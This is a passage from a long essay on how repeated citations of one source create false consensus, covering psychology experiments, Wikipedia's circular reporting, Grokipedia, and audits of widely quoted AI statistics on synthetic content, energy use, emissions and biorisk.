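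The exception was the claim about a bear on the school grounds, for which the sources were students who said they had or had not seen one. Four articles quoting one student barely changed anyone's opinion, so people can discount copies when it is obvious that everything depends on what one person saw. Forecasts lack that cue, and the forecast about Japan's economy is a much better model for the claims in policy documents than the bear sighting.

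### When readers do discount copies

People may underrate independent experts more than they overrate copies. Economists often work from the same official statistics, so four who agree may provide little more evidence than one. Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes (2022) tested this idea in *Getting to the source of the illusion of consensus*. *How can we get better at discerning misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (Nazaroff, 2022) describes how the researchers first reproduced the illusion with articles on a fictional tax policy, then told some readers of the independent articles that the sources had used different data and methods. These readers were more convinced than the people who had read copies. Since nobody told the readers of copies anything new, the difference must have arisen because the other readers gave the independent sources more weight.

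In two further experiments, with 200 and 365 people, the team used invented social media posts about an election in a fictional country. Four posts predicted that one candidate would win, and a fifth predicted that a rival would. The four posts cited either the same polling company or four clearly independent ones. People found the independent polls more convincing, but they still gave some weight to repeated citations of a single company. Connor Desai suggested to Nazaroff that repetition makes a claim familiar, or that people assume news outlets all cite one pollster because it is the best.

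The second explanation is close to Coady's defence of followers who are good judges of experts, and it is reasonable if the outlets did compare pollsters before choosing one. But people may make this kind of inference too readily. They tend to take agreement as a sign of competence, and *How wise is the crowd* (Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier, 2025) points out that standard theories of crowd wisdom give only limited grounds for doing so.

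Polls are also an easy case, because everybody knows what a poll measures. Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2022), in *Source independence affects argument persuasiveness when the relevance is clear*, tested 12 more ordinary claims, such as that narcissists are more politically engaged. In their first two experiments, with about 110 people each, four shares of one source changed opinions as much as shares of four different sources. Independence mattered only in the third, where the people posting wrote that the study had changed their minds. Even there, the effect was small and the statistical support was weak. For posts that argued *against* a claim, the effect seemed to be reversed, with shares of one source changing opinions more than shares of different sources.

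The argument Alister and colleagues draw from this is better than the data behind it. People often share an article they have barely read because it fits what they already think. If four people each formed a view for their own reasons, their views are still independent even if they all link to the same article. The same could be true of footnotes. An analyst who has followed drones for years might cite the think-tank paper only because an editor wanted a reference. The argument works for a general view, such as that drones will matter to cities, but hardly for a figure as specific as 30 percent, because four analysts are unlikely to reach it separately.

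Averages also hide large differences between people. In *Sensitivity to Online Consensus Effects Within Individuals and Claim Types* (Alister, Ransom and colleagues, 2024), each participant judged 60 claims, enough to measure each person's sensitivity. About a third responded to whether sources were independent. Three quarters of these preferred independent sources, and the rest preferred a shared source just as strongly. The journal version, *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, covers 78 American adults and reports that most were insensitive to whether sources were independent or shared, though almost all moved towards whatever view the posts agreed on.

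The number of copies also matters. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025) showed people one post for and one against genetically modified crops, then nine more in favour, three at a time. Each post came from a different news outlet. For one group they all cited the same expert, and for the other each cited a new one. Confidence rose about equally in both groups after the first three extra posts. After that, it kept rising in the group that saw new experts and stayed flat in the other. A second experiment, with posts against the crops, had similar results.

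These results are fairly encouraging about readers, although the two experiments had fewer than 300 participants combined and covered a single topic. Participants eventually stopped counting further copies of a claim as evidence, but they didn't discount the first few, which had already influenced them. The drone forecast appeared in four publications, so a reader of it would be at about the point where participants could not yet tell copies from independent sources.

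Real readers also have less information about a claim's source than the participants, who could see the expert's name in every article. The committee print, for example, omits the drone founder.

### Repetition with no source at all

Repetition can make a claim more believable even when no source vouches for it. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect and have reproduced it in dozens of experiments since 1977. Participants see some statements, do something else, and then rate the truth of a list that mixes the old statements with new ones. They rate the old ones as truer.

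In *Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One*, Pillai and Fazio (2024) tested whether varying the wording or the number of sources changes how true repeated headlines seem, in three experiments with 718 Americans. In the first, 262 people read real news headlines shown without sources and rated how interesting they were. Some headlines appeared three times in the same words, and others appeared in three differently worded versions from different outlets. Both kinds then seemed truer than new headlines, by about the same amount. In the other two experiments, it made no difference whether one social media user shared a headline three times or three users shared it once each.

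Their explanation is that a familiar idea is easier to process, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. If so, the effect has little to do with weighing evidence. A careful reader could work out that the agency report, the hearing and the committee print all depend on one founder, and still find "30 percent of parcels" more plausible than "12 percent" just because they had seen it before. Rewording the claim in each document would not prevent this.

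All the headlines in this study were true, so repetition moved people toward correct beliefs. Fazio, Brashier and colleagues found in *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (2015) that repetition also made false statements more believable, even to people who knew the correct answer. Connor Desai and colleagues cite an experiment in which people saw trivia statements up to 16 times over two weeks, and exposures after the first five to ten had little further effect.

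### Few experiments on officials

Nearly all of these participants were members of the public who answered surveys for a few dollars. Officials might do better, since they read documents for a living, or worse, since they have less time. Few experiments have studied officials or legislators, and the better-known ones test other questions.

The most ambitious experiment is probably *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021), which involved 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. The researchers told some mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes, which made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters. In a related experiment, officials were willing to pay for research findings and valued studies with larger samples more. Officials can evidently respond to the quality of evidence when someone shows it to them,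 but it is unknown whether they would respond to a note that four reports share one source.

For a Danish experiment reported in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2019) asked 954 politicians to interpret simple figures on the performance of public services. The politicians often misread figures that went against their political views, and giving them more evidence made the misreading worse. Committee members who like the drone forecast may therefore accept a fourth citation without asking where it came from, and those who oppose it may dismiss four citations even if they are sound.

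### Wikipedia in chemistry papers and court judgments

Survey experiments measure opinions a few minutes after reading, but two field experiments led by Neil Thompson, an innovation researcher at MIT, measured what professionals wrote months or years later.

*Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia* (Thompson and Hanley, 2018) describes an experiment in which chemistry students wrote about forty articles on advanced topics that Wikipedia lacked. The researchers uploaded a randomly chosen half in January 2015 and kept the rest back for comparison. The wording of later papers in chemistry journals moved closer to that of the students' articles on the uploaded topics than on the other topics.

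Thompson and Hanley also had data on thousands of ordinary Wikipedia articles, whose wording tends to resemble that of later research. Much of this resemblance could arise because encyclopedia editors and scientists follow the same developments. By comparing the resemblance with the experiment's results, Thompson and Hanley estimated that Wikipedia caused about a third of it. Researchers with poor access to journals seemed to benefit most.

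The second experiment, *Trial by Internet* (2022), concerned Irish law. Thompson, Flanagan and colleagues had law students write more than 150 articles on Irish Supreme Court decisions, and again uploaded a random half to Wikipedia. Having a Wikipedia article increased judges' citations of a decision by more than 20 percent. The judgments also echoed the articles' wording. The increase came mainly from the High Court, a busy lower court, and was mostly absent in higher courts, which fits the idea that people with heavy workloads rely on summaries.

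Neither experiment involved policy documents, but the people who write them, like the High Court judges, are often short of time and working outside their specialty. If they behave similarly, a Wikipedia entry could affect which reports an agency cites and how it describes them. No footnote would reveal this, since the writers would cite the reports, just as the judges properly cited the original decisions and not the encyclopedia. Two analysts who started from the same entry might cite the same three reports and appear to have found them independently. Neither Overton's software nor Greenberg's method could detect the entry's influence.

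The new articles were accurate as far as anyone knows, so the experiments show that an entry has influence, but not that it spreads errors. A good entry with links to the original research would help a writer check a weak forecast.

### How Wikipedia came to cite its own error

This help fails when reporting is circular. Wikipedia's volunteers keep a list of real incidents like the fictional one in the xkcd strip about the scroll lock key. One of the best documented concerns the coati, a South American relative of the raccoon. Eric Randall reconstructed it for *The New Yorker* in *How a Raccoon Became an Aardvark* (2014).

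1. In July 2008 Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old from New York, edited the entry on coatis to add that people also call them Brazilian aardvarks. He had made the name up after he and his brother mistook some coatis for aardvarks on holiday. He gave no source and expected somebody to delete it.
2. Nobody did. When he searched for the name about a year later, he found it on hundreds of websites.
3. British newspapers began to use it, among them *The Independent* and the *Daily Mail*. So did a book from the University of Chicago Press.
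4. The Wikipedia entry acquired a footnote for the name, to a 2010 article in *The Telegraph*.

By the last step the joke had better support than many true statements in the encyclopedia. Randall could expose it because Breves was willing to talk and because a web search found no use of the name before the edit. Unlike most policy documents, Wikipedia also keeps a dated copy of every past version of an entry, so anyone can see that the name appeared in the entry two years before the article cited for it was published.

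Wikipedia's *Verifiability* policy is meant to prevent this. Any editor may remove a statement that has no source, and anyone who restores it must supply one. The policy also forbids citing Wikipedia, websites that copy it, or publications that take their material from it. The ban on such publications is hard to enforce, because a journalist who takes a nickname from Wikipedia rarely says so. Editors remove an unsourced statement only if one of them cares enough to object, and they have little reason to object to an animal's nickname. A forecast about drones might get through for the same reason.

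The claim also became true in a small way, because some people came to know coatis as Brazilian aardvarks after newspapers and a university press used the name.

### Encyclopedias written by machines

In October 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its language model, Grok. It opened with 885,279 articles, and Fortune (2025) reported that many of them cited Wikipedia at the end. According to *Epistemic Substitution* (2025), Grok also chooses the sources, and readers can suggest corrections but cannot make them.

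*What did Elon change?* (2025), the first full comparison of Grokipedia and Wikipedia, found that Grokipedia entries cite twice as many sources, which makes them look well supported, but that a smaller share of those sources is reliable. Grokipedia relies more on academic and government sources, but also more on material posted by users. The reliability ratings come partly from lists made by Wikipedia's editors, which gives Wikipedia an advantage. Even without those lists, Grokipedia's 42 citations of the neo-Nazi site Stormfront, which Wikipedia never cites, would be objectionable.

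Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, checked Grokipedia's entry on himself in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026). He counted 32 errors in 5,600 words labeled "fact-checked by Grok", though only seven looked like pure invention. A second entry gave him the baseball career of another Bill Adair, who died in 2002. He found no errors in Wikipedia's 700-word entry on him, but thought it dwelt on trivia and lacked criticism of his work. He also credits Grok with finding details that volunteers miss. One man's biography is a tiny sample, though Adair is unusually well placed to check his own.

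Chatbots soon began to cite Grokipedia. In January 2026 *The Guardian* put more than a dozen questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the answers cited Grokipedia nine times. Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia* mentions questions about the Iranian government's ties to a telecommunications company and about a historian who testified in a trial over Holocaust denial. On the Iranian company, ChatGPT repeated a claim from Grokipedia that was stronger than the one in Wikipedia. heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* reports that material from the site also appeared in answers from Anthropic's Claude.

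These subjects were fairly obscure, which may not be a coincidence. According to *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of the sources behind four AI search tools, experts worry that such tools fall back on machine-written pages when authoritative ones are missing. Authoritative pages are often missing for speculative forecasts, which attract plenty of interest but hardly any research.

AI answers still cite Grokipedia far less often than Wikipedia. Ahrefs, a company that sells web traffic data, counted about 24.9 million citations of Wikipedia and 356,200 of Grokipedia in March 2026, a ratio of about 70 to one, or 14 to one per page, according to Everything-PR's *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026). Ong (2025) ranks Wikipedia second, behind Reddit, in *The 50 Most-Cited Websites in ChatGPT (November 2026)*, a list that Ahrefs keeps up to date.

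The two encyclopedias are also far from independent. Ahrefs compared 10,000 pairs of entries on the same topics and found an average similarity in meaning of 0.79, on a scale where 1 is identical. Any two entries on the same topic would be somewhat similar, but Grok started from copies of hundreds of thousands of Wikipedia articles. A chatbot answer that cites both encyclopedias may therefore be citing the same Wikipedia sentence twice.

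Copies of an encyclopedia entry can also keep an error after the original is corrected. Renée DiResta and Ronald Robertson found that Grokipedia had stopped processing suggested edits in April 2026. When they suggested adding that SpaceX had gone public, other users had been waiting since June for the same change, according to the account that Masnick (2026) quotes on the blog Techdirt. Updates resumed in late September. If Wikipedia's volunteers had corrected an error in May, the old version would have stayed on Grokipedia all summer, where a chatbot could have cited it and a hurried writer could have used it. A Wikipedia editor could then have restored the error, citing that writer's article. Nobody has yet measured how often this happens.

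Chatbots' choice of sources may be improving. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows*, reports that government health, research and regulatory sites have climbed the American rankings while explainer sites have fallen. However, most answers to people who used the free version without logging in involved no web search, so they came with no retrieved sources to check. An official site is also not necessarily a root source. The Commerce Department's 1998 report was not one, yet it would have counted as one of the better results for a question about internet traffic.

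## Two AI statistics followed back to their sources

In 2022 Europol, the European Union's police agency, published *Facing reality?*, a report on deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made videos, pictures or recordings of things that never happened. Page 5 contains an estimate from unnamed experts that "as much as 90 % of online content may be synthetically generated by 2026".

In footnote 4, the report cites only Nina Schick's 2020 book *Deepfakes: The Coming Infocalypse* for the estimate and gives no page number. A reader could easily assume that the estimate came from the report's own research, because the introduction describes desk research, consultations and workshops with more than 80 law enforcement experts.

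### One chief executive becomes "experts"

*That Time We Tried To Make Sense of a Statistic*, a piece in the American magazine Reason, starts from a New York Times article in which "some experts" predicted that as much as 90 percent of online content could be synthetic within a few years. The Times article linked to Europol's report. The Reason writer then found the passage with the number by searching for "90" in Amazon's preview of Schick's book.

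Schick had interviewed Victor Riparbelli, the founder and chief executive of Synthesia, a London company that makes AI-generated videos for businesses. Riparbelli believed that synthetic video might account for up to 90 percent of all *video* content in as little as three to five years. The book came out in August 2020, so his forecast was for roughly 2023 to 2025.

Europol attributed one man's claim to "experts" and extended it from video to all online content. It also gave a later date without explaining why. Three to five years from Europol's own report would be 2025 to 2027, so somebody may have counted from when the claim was repeated instead of when it was first made, as the witness did in the invented drone chain, but that is only a guess. Europol did keep the hedges "as much as" and "may".

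The wider scope may partly reflect Schick's own views. In an interview published in February 2021, she told the marketing consultant Mark Schaefer that within five to seven years it would become increasingly evident that AI would wholly or partly generate all the content people engage with. Schaefer (2021), in *The hope and peril of synthetic content*, recalled that one expert in her book had said three to five years. A biography of Schick published by SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, describes the book as predicting that AI will generate over 90 percent of online content by 2030. So Europol had some reason to think Schick expected AI to dominate more than video, but the passage containing the number is about video and reports one man's opinion.

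Riparbelli also had something to sell. Readers of Schick's book could take that into account because it describes his business, but Europol's readers could not. Schick herself advises Synthesia, according to the SAG-AFTRA biography. The biography gives no start date, so she may have had no tie to the company when she wrote the book.

In an essay for Fortune (2025), Riparbelli wrote that five years earlier he had made a bolder forecast, that 95 percent of internet content would be AI-generated by 2025. He may have made both forecasts, or he may be misremembering the first. Neither the essay's opening nor the passage from the book includes a calculation. The book is still more likely to be the root source, because it contains the 90 percent figure and Europol cites it.

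### How the police agency became the forecaster

Later writers mostly credited Europol. In 2023, the market research firm EMARKETER called the forecast "a study by Europol" in *Navigating the AI content boom*. A book chapter, *The Impact of Synthetic Content*, calls it a prediction by Europol and a "staggering statistic". The news site Axios left out both hedges in *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet*.

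| Document | Share | Of what | By when | Source named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schick's book, 2020 | Up to 90% | Video | In as little as three to five years | Victor Riparbelli |
| Europol, 2022 | As much as 90% | Online content | 2026 | "Experts" |
| New York Times | As much as 90% | Online content | Within a few years | "Some experts" |
| EMARKETER, 2023 | As much as 90% | Online information | 2026 | Europol |
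| *The Impact of Synthetic Content* | Up to 90% | Online content | 2026 | Europol |
| Axios | 90% | Online content | 2026 | Europol |

In April 2024 the trends newsletter ZINE published the 90 percent forecast, and a reader questioned it. ZINE's editor, Matt Klein, replied in *Sourcing Truth* (2024) that he had thought the number hyperbolic. But he had taken it from the website Futurism, which had taken it from Europol, and he thought that was "not a shabby source."

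Klein thought the number was too high, but he set that judgement aside because the number carried Europol's name. People in an information cascade set aside their private signals in the same way. His reasoning would have been sound if Europol had examined the forecast, but its report contains no sign that anyone did.

### What people found when 2026 came

The Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, published the most useful check in August 2026. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested a random sample of 10,000 English-language web pages, collected that July, with a program that detects AI writing. One page in ten showed significant signs of AI authorship. In samples from the first half of the year, the share was about 9 percent on .com sites and about 1 percent on .edu and .gov sites.

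Much of the web is older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Among pages with a publication date after that release, 35 percent showed signs of AI authorship. This figure is less certain, because only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a date that software can read, and dated pages are not a random selection of the web, according to Pew Research Center's methodology.

Graphite, a firm that advises companies on search rankings, got a higher number from a different kind of page. It analysed 65,000 articles and lists published between January 2020 and May 2025. According to Axios, AI-generated articles briefly outnumbered human-written ones in November 2024, and the two have been roughly equal since.

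Pew found a smaller AI-generated share than Graphite, 35 percent compared with about half, even though it used a looser definition. Pew counted any text that its detector scored at 0.2 or higher on a scale from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI), which includes pages that a person wrote and a chatbot edited. Graphite counted an article only if its detector attributed at least half of the text to AI. The gap probably comes from differences in the kind of page and the period. Graphite looked at articles and lists, which content farms produce in bulk, while Pew's sample could include any page with text on it. Pew's 35 percent also combines pages from late 2022, when few people used chatbots, with pages from 2026.

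Detection errors probably matter less. Pew's program flagged about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT, and nearly all of those flags must have been false alarms. Graphite's detector flagged 4.2 percent of articles from before ChatGPT and missed 0.6 percent of those that Graphite had generated with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. At Graphite's error rates, a measured share of 50 percent would mean a true share of about 48 percent. The detector could do worse on text from other models or on text that people have edited.

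Both studies drew their pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that largely misses pages behind a login or paywall and that some publishers block. Neither study counted images, audio or video, and Pew also left out every language except English. Because both studies relied on the same archive, their findings that the share is well below 90 percent are not fully independent, although a third study, which used the Internet Archive, found AI text on 35 percent of newly published websites.

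For text on the public web, the forecast attributed to Europol was wrong by a wide margin. Read literally, it was close to impossible, because AI could account for 90 percent of everything online only if there were nine AI-made pages for every page that people had written and left there. Pew's two shares allow a rough estimate of the error. If the pages with dates are typical, only about a quarter of the pages in the July sample can be newer than ChatGPT. Even if AI had written all of them, the total would have been about 26 percent.

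A defender of the forecast could point to its wording. *Reason* joked that Riparbelli's prediction had technically come true already, because the share was between 0 and 90 percent. Europol also defined synthetic media as anything AI has generated *or manipulated*. Most phone cameras now process pictures with machine learning, so a generous reader could count a large share of new photographs as synthetic.

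The forecast was also right about the direction. AI's share of new pages rose from almost nothing to between a third and a half in less than four years, and an official who had dismissed the forecast entirely because of its weak source would have been badly unprepared.

Riparbelli's forecast for video has not been checked. Pew and Graphite tested the claim that Europol turned it into, and nobody seems to have counted synthetic video in a comparable way. Such a count would have to specify whether it measures uploads or viewing, since a million short AI clips that nobody watches could be a large share of uploads and a tiny share of viewing. A similar gap exists for text, where Graphite found that AI had generated only 14 percent of the articles that rank in Google Search, far below its share of new articles.

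### A measurement starts to change too

Graphite's count has begun to change in the same way as the forecast. *Information manipulation in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (Bentzen, 2025), a December briefing from the European Parliament's research service, cites Europol's deepfake report for a warning that criminals and propagandists would use the technology more. The briefing then cites an unnamed report from October 2025 for the amount of AI material online. It states that AI-generated *content* had overtaken human-made content by November 2024 and reached 52 percent in May 2025.

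The dates match Graphite's study, so it is almost certainly the source. But Graphite counted only articles and lists, and the briefing applies the result to all content, much as Europol widened a forecast about video. "Overtaken" and "reached" also suggest that the share keeps rising, whereas Axios described two roughly equal shares. A member of the European Parliament who read the briefing could reasonably conclude that AI makes most online content, but seven months later Pew found signs of AI-generated content on one page in ten.

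### Ten times a Google search

The claim that a ChatGPT query uses ten times as much electricity as a Google search resembles Mark Mills's 1999 estimates of the internet's electricity use. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov et al., 2025) traces the claim to two numbers unrelated to ChatGPT.

1. In 2009 Google wrote in a blog post that an average search used 0.0003 kilowatt-hours, or 0.3 watt-hours. A watt-hour is the energy that a one-watt device uses in an hour.
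2. In February 2023 John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, told Reuters that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search.
3. In October 2023 the researcher Alex de Vries multiplied the two in the journal *Joule* and got about 3 watt-hours for each exchange with a language model.
4. Journalists and industry analysts then wrote that a ChatGPT query uses 3 watt-hours, ten times as much as a search.

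Hennessy was talking about money, and the Reuters article was about how chatbots would affect search companies' profits. Reuters also reported that the expense would fall quickly. Energy is only part of that expense, since the chips also cost a great deal. Luccioni and colleagues also point out that Hennessy had no connection with OpenAI or with Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computers. By 2023 the search figure was 14 years old and described a search engine that worked quite differently.

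The calculation also cannot support the comparison, because De Vries assumed from the start that an exchange uses ten times as much energy as a search. An article that gives both "3 watt-hours" and "ten times a search" is therefore making the same claim twice.

De Vries had a second source, which most retellings leave out. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis had estimated how many servers ChatGPT needed in early 2023. If those servers ran at full power all day and answered 195 million requests, each request would use at most 2.9 watt-hours. This figure is supporting evidence that does not depend on Hennessy or the 2009 blog post, but it is an upper limit based on an outsider's guess about OpenAI's equipment.

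The number soon appeared in reports that energy planners read. In January 2024 the International Energy Agency compared 2.9 watt-hours for a ChatGPT request with 0.3 for a Google search. It calculated that nine billion such requests a day would need almost 10 terawatt-hours a year. At 0.3 watt-hours a request, the same calculation gives about 1 terawatt-hour. The Electric Power Research Institute used the same pair of numbers that May, without the original "at most".

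### What 100 news articles did with it

To see how far the claim had spread, Luccioni and colleagues searched Google News for "ChatGPT energy consumption" in April 2025 and read 100 of the articles that came up.

| What the article contained | Share |
|---|---|
| 3 watt-hours per query, or ten times a search | 53% |
| Another precise number for a ChatGPT query | 22% |
| Only global figures for data centres | 11% |
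| Other topics | 8% |
| An explicit call for caution or transparency | 5% |

Luccioni and colleagues report that articles in the first two groups, which together make up 75 percent, repeated an estimate without mentioning uncertainty or even citing a source. Those in the second group often compared ChatGPT's consumption with that of a number of American households or light bulbs, probably by converting the same 3 watt-hours. A reader who saw "3 watt-hours" in one newspaper and "thousands of homes" in another would think they came from separate measurements, and software that searches for matching numbers would miss the connection.

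The sample was the results one search engine returned for one phrase, so 53 percent is not a good estimate for the press as a whole, but it describes fairly well what a hurried official would have found with the same search.

### Measurements since 2023

Better numbers began to appear in 2025. In February the research group Epoch AI estimated that a typical ChatGPT query used about 0.3 watt-hours. In June Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave an average of 0.34 watt-hours but did not explain how the company had calculated it. Google published the most detailed account in August, reporting that the median text prompt to its Gemini chatbot used 0.24 watt-hours, including cooling and idle machines.

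All three are about a tenth of the famous number, and they happen to be close to what Google reported for a search in 2009. They still need some care, because Google and OpenAI benefit from low figures. A median also doesn't show how much the longest requests use, and by 2026 a single request could keep an AI agent working for hours.

It is harder to tell whether 3 watt-hours was wrong in 2023. Google reported that the energy used by its median prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year. If so, the same kind of prompt would have used about 8 watt-hours in 2024, more than twice the figure that critics call exaggerated. Luccioni and colleagues list measurements for models that anyone can download. A thousand queries used 0.06 watt-hours on a tiny language model and 3,426 on Command-R Plus, a large one, which is over 3 watt-hours per query for the larger model's processors alone. De Vries's estimate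 may therefore have been about right for some chatbots of its time, even though its best-known sources were a remark about money and an old blog post. The mistake was to keep quoting it as a fact about ChatGPT after the models had changed.

The ratio between the energy used by an AI query and by a search is less reliable than the watt-hour figure for the query. The figure for a search still dates from 2009, and Google now puts an AI-written summary above many of its results, so a search often includes a query to a language model.

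Companies could have ended most of this guessing earlier. Luccioni and colleagues examined 754 notable AI models released between 2010 and early 2025. The share whose developers directly reported energy use or emissions peaked at 10 percent in 2022 and then fell sharply. In May 2025, 84 percent of usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many models, went to models whose developers had disclosed nothing that outsiders could use to estimate the models' environmental impact. Secrecy about internet traffic left the same kind of gap in the 1990s.

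### Five cars

The claim that "training an AI model emits as much carbon as five cars in their lifetimes" comes from a 2019 paper in which Emma Strubell and two colleagues estimated the emissions from developing several language models. Their largest figure was 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, about five times what an American car emits over its life, including fuel. That figure was for neural architecture search, in which a computer tries thousands of designs to find a good one. Developers do this rarely and can reuse the result. The paper's smallest figure, for training one ordinary model, was 11.8 kilograms, about 24,000 times less.

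One of the researchers posted the table on Twitter, where the comparison to five cars caught people's attention. *MIT Technology Review* and *Forbes* picked up the story, and people came to treat the most extreme case as typical of AI training. Nine of the 100 articles from 2025 still repeated the estimate. Strubell co-wrote *Misinformation by Omission*, so the person who made the estimate helped to correct its misuse, as Jane Clemmensen did with her figure for the cost of bad power.

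The 284-tonne estimate was too high even for the search itself. Strubell's team did not have Google's records, so it had to assume what hardware ran the search and how large the trial models were. In 2021 David Patterson and colleagues at Google calculated that the search had emitted about 3.2 tonnes. Their figure was lower mainly because Google had used small trial models and efficient machines. Google was checking a claim about its own work, but only Google had the records.

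The alarm about training had some basis, because models grew. Google reports emissions of 1,248 tonnes for training its Gemma family of models, and Meta reports 11,390 tonnes for its Llama 3 family. These are over 4 times and about 40 times the original estimate, and the Llama 3 figure is equivalent to roughly 200 cars. A journalist who wrote in 2024 that training a leading model emits as much as five cars would have been citing a misapplied and mistaken number that greatly understated the emissions.

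### Five to ten percent of the world's emissions

Some poorly supported statistics also favour AI. Companies that sell AI often claim that it could cut global greenhouse gas emissions by up to 10 percent. Luccioni and colleagues traced this claim to a 2021 report by the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG). BCG wrote that "research shows" AI could mitigate 5 to 10 percent of emissions by 2030, about as much as the European Union emits in a year. The same range appeared in a 2023 BCG report commissioned by Google. *Misinformation by Omission* mistakenly places the 2023 report before COP26, a climate summit held in 2021.

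BCG says the range reflects its experience of using AI to improve clients' operations. The later report describes the kinds of project in more detail but includes no calculation extending their results to the whole planet. Anyone who cites both reports is therefore citing the same consultancy's judgement twice. Writers who give the figure as "up to 10 percent" also omit the lower end of the range.

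A proper estimate would have to establish what would have happened without AI, because software saves nothing at a factory that was going to replace its boilers anyway. It would also have to subtract rebound effects, in which people use more of something once it becomes cheaper. If AI makes lorries 10 percent more efficient and companies respond by sending 5 percent more of them, about half the saving is lost. A consultancy's clients are companies that chose to pay for improvements, so their results may not apply to other companies.

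None of this shows that the 5 to 10 percent figure is too high. AI might lead to larger cuts through better batteries or cheaper solar cells, or it might raise emissions overall. Patterson could correct the five-cars figure because Strubell's team had published its assumptions. BCG hasn't published its own, so nobody can correct its figure in the same way.

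## Claims of catastrophic AI risk and what their citations rest on

In 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, published *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a paper for policymakers. It mainly argued that some future AI models may be too dangerous to release openly for anyone to download and modify. One reason it gave was that these models could help people without expertise make biological weapons. The paper did not argue this point in depth and relied mostly on citations.

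In *Propaganda or Science*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023) followed all of those citations and checked each source for two kinds of evidence. The first was that a language model gives people dangerous information they could not easily get from a search engine or a textbook. The second was that a lack of information is what stops people from making such weapons. For atomic bombs, by comparison, the main obstacle is probably getting refined uranium.

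| Source cited | What it contains | Main weakness, according to 1a3orn |
|---|---|---|
| Two papers on AI agents in chemistry | Agents that relied on tools and instructions from human experts | Hardly about this danger |
| OpenAI's published notes on testing GPT-4 | GPT-4 re-engineered some compounds that were already public | No sign that it beat a web search |
| A blog post by Anthropic and a news report of its chief executive's testimony | The company's judgement that AI could speed up misuse | Nobody outside can see the data |
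| An essay on AI and biological misuse | Hypotheses that the essay itself calls "still largely speculative" | No experiment |
| An experiment with students and chatbots | Students with no scientific training got relevant information from chatbots | No control group |

Both citations to Anthropic have the same original source. Biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours testing the company's models, and Anthropic concluded that the effects were "likely small today, but growing relatively fast". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told Congress much the same.

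In the experiment, three groups of three or four students asked chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The researchers concluded that language models would make dangerous pathogens widely accessible, but no group tried the same task with only a search engine. The students would probably have collected similar material even if chatbots were no better than a web search, so the result is almost no evidence that chatbots add to the danger.

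1a3orn writes that "a surprising number" of citations lead back to this experiment and describes four routes to it, but gives no total. The GovAI paper cites the experiment twice. It also cites the essay on misuse and a statement from a biosecurity meeting, both of which cite the experiment. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, also cited the experiment in an overview of catastrophic risks, to support the claim that AI *will* increase the number of people who could commit bioterrorism.

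1a3orn concluded that the GovAI paper made the evidence seem far stronger than it was. Apart from Anthropic's unseen data, nothing in the citation chain could have shown that open models were safe, because no study compared them with anything. 1a3orn also found that one charitable funder, Open Philanthropy, had supported most of the organisations involved, and wondered whether it had paid for research to cite in support of a policy it already wanted. That is hard to establish from grants and citations. Open Philanthropy had also supported the Future of Humanity Institute, where a researcher wrote the paper that 1a3orn cites for the view that knowledge is not the main obstacle.

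The audit is a little harsh in one case. 1a3orn objects that the essay on misuse cannot support GovAI's sentence about what models "could" do, but "could" is roughly what the essay claims. The problem is instead that a reader would expect a citation there to lead to more than a hypothesis.

### The replies

Several readers answered that the GovAI paper was about future models. A footnote reads "we do not claim that existing models are already too risky", and the paper does not recommend banning the open models of the time. 1a3orn accepted that the distinction between existing and future models deserved more attention, but replied that the paper made factual claims about models in the indefinite future and recommendations for action soon. A forecast about later models also needs evidence of a trend, and an experiment with the chatbots of 2023 could provide at most one data point.

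An employee of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, agreed that none of the papers showed that existing models increased the risk. But the employee argued that people in the field often have evidence they consider too dangerous to publish, and that their views make more sense in light of this. The employee also acknowledged that if someone misreads a secret example, nobody can correct them. 1a3orn replied that an organisation that wants new laws because of secret information should make the rest of its reasoning exceptionally clear and pay trusted critics to examine it.

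The third reply came from an author of a newer study, which appeared while 1a3orn was writing. In that study, some of the researchers behind the first experiment asked people with some biology training to question a modified version of Llama 2, Meta's open model. It had no search-only group either. The author agreed that one would have made the study substantially more rigorous, and said the team had discussed including one beforehand and decided against it. The author also agreed that the study did not show that current open models significantly increase the risk.

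However, the author stood by the claim about future models. A good language model can explain and troubleshoot as well as supply facts, so it is more like a cheap tutor than a library. Anyone sure that such models will never help with biological weapons should also be willing to bet that they will have no effect on pharmaceutical research. This argument doesn't depend on either experiment, so their lack of control groups doesn't weaken it.

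### What controlled studies found

Researchers use "uplift" to mean the extra ability that AI gives a person compared with existing tools such as a web search. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the published attempts to measure uplift for biological attacks and found four.

| Study | Participants | Comparison with web search | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
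| The 2023 experiment with students | 9 to 12 | No | "Potential for uplift" |
| RAND | 45 | Yes | No statistically significant uplift |
| OpenAI, with GPT-4 | 100 | Yes | No statistically significant uplift |
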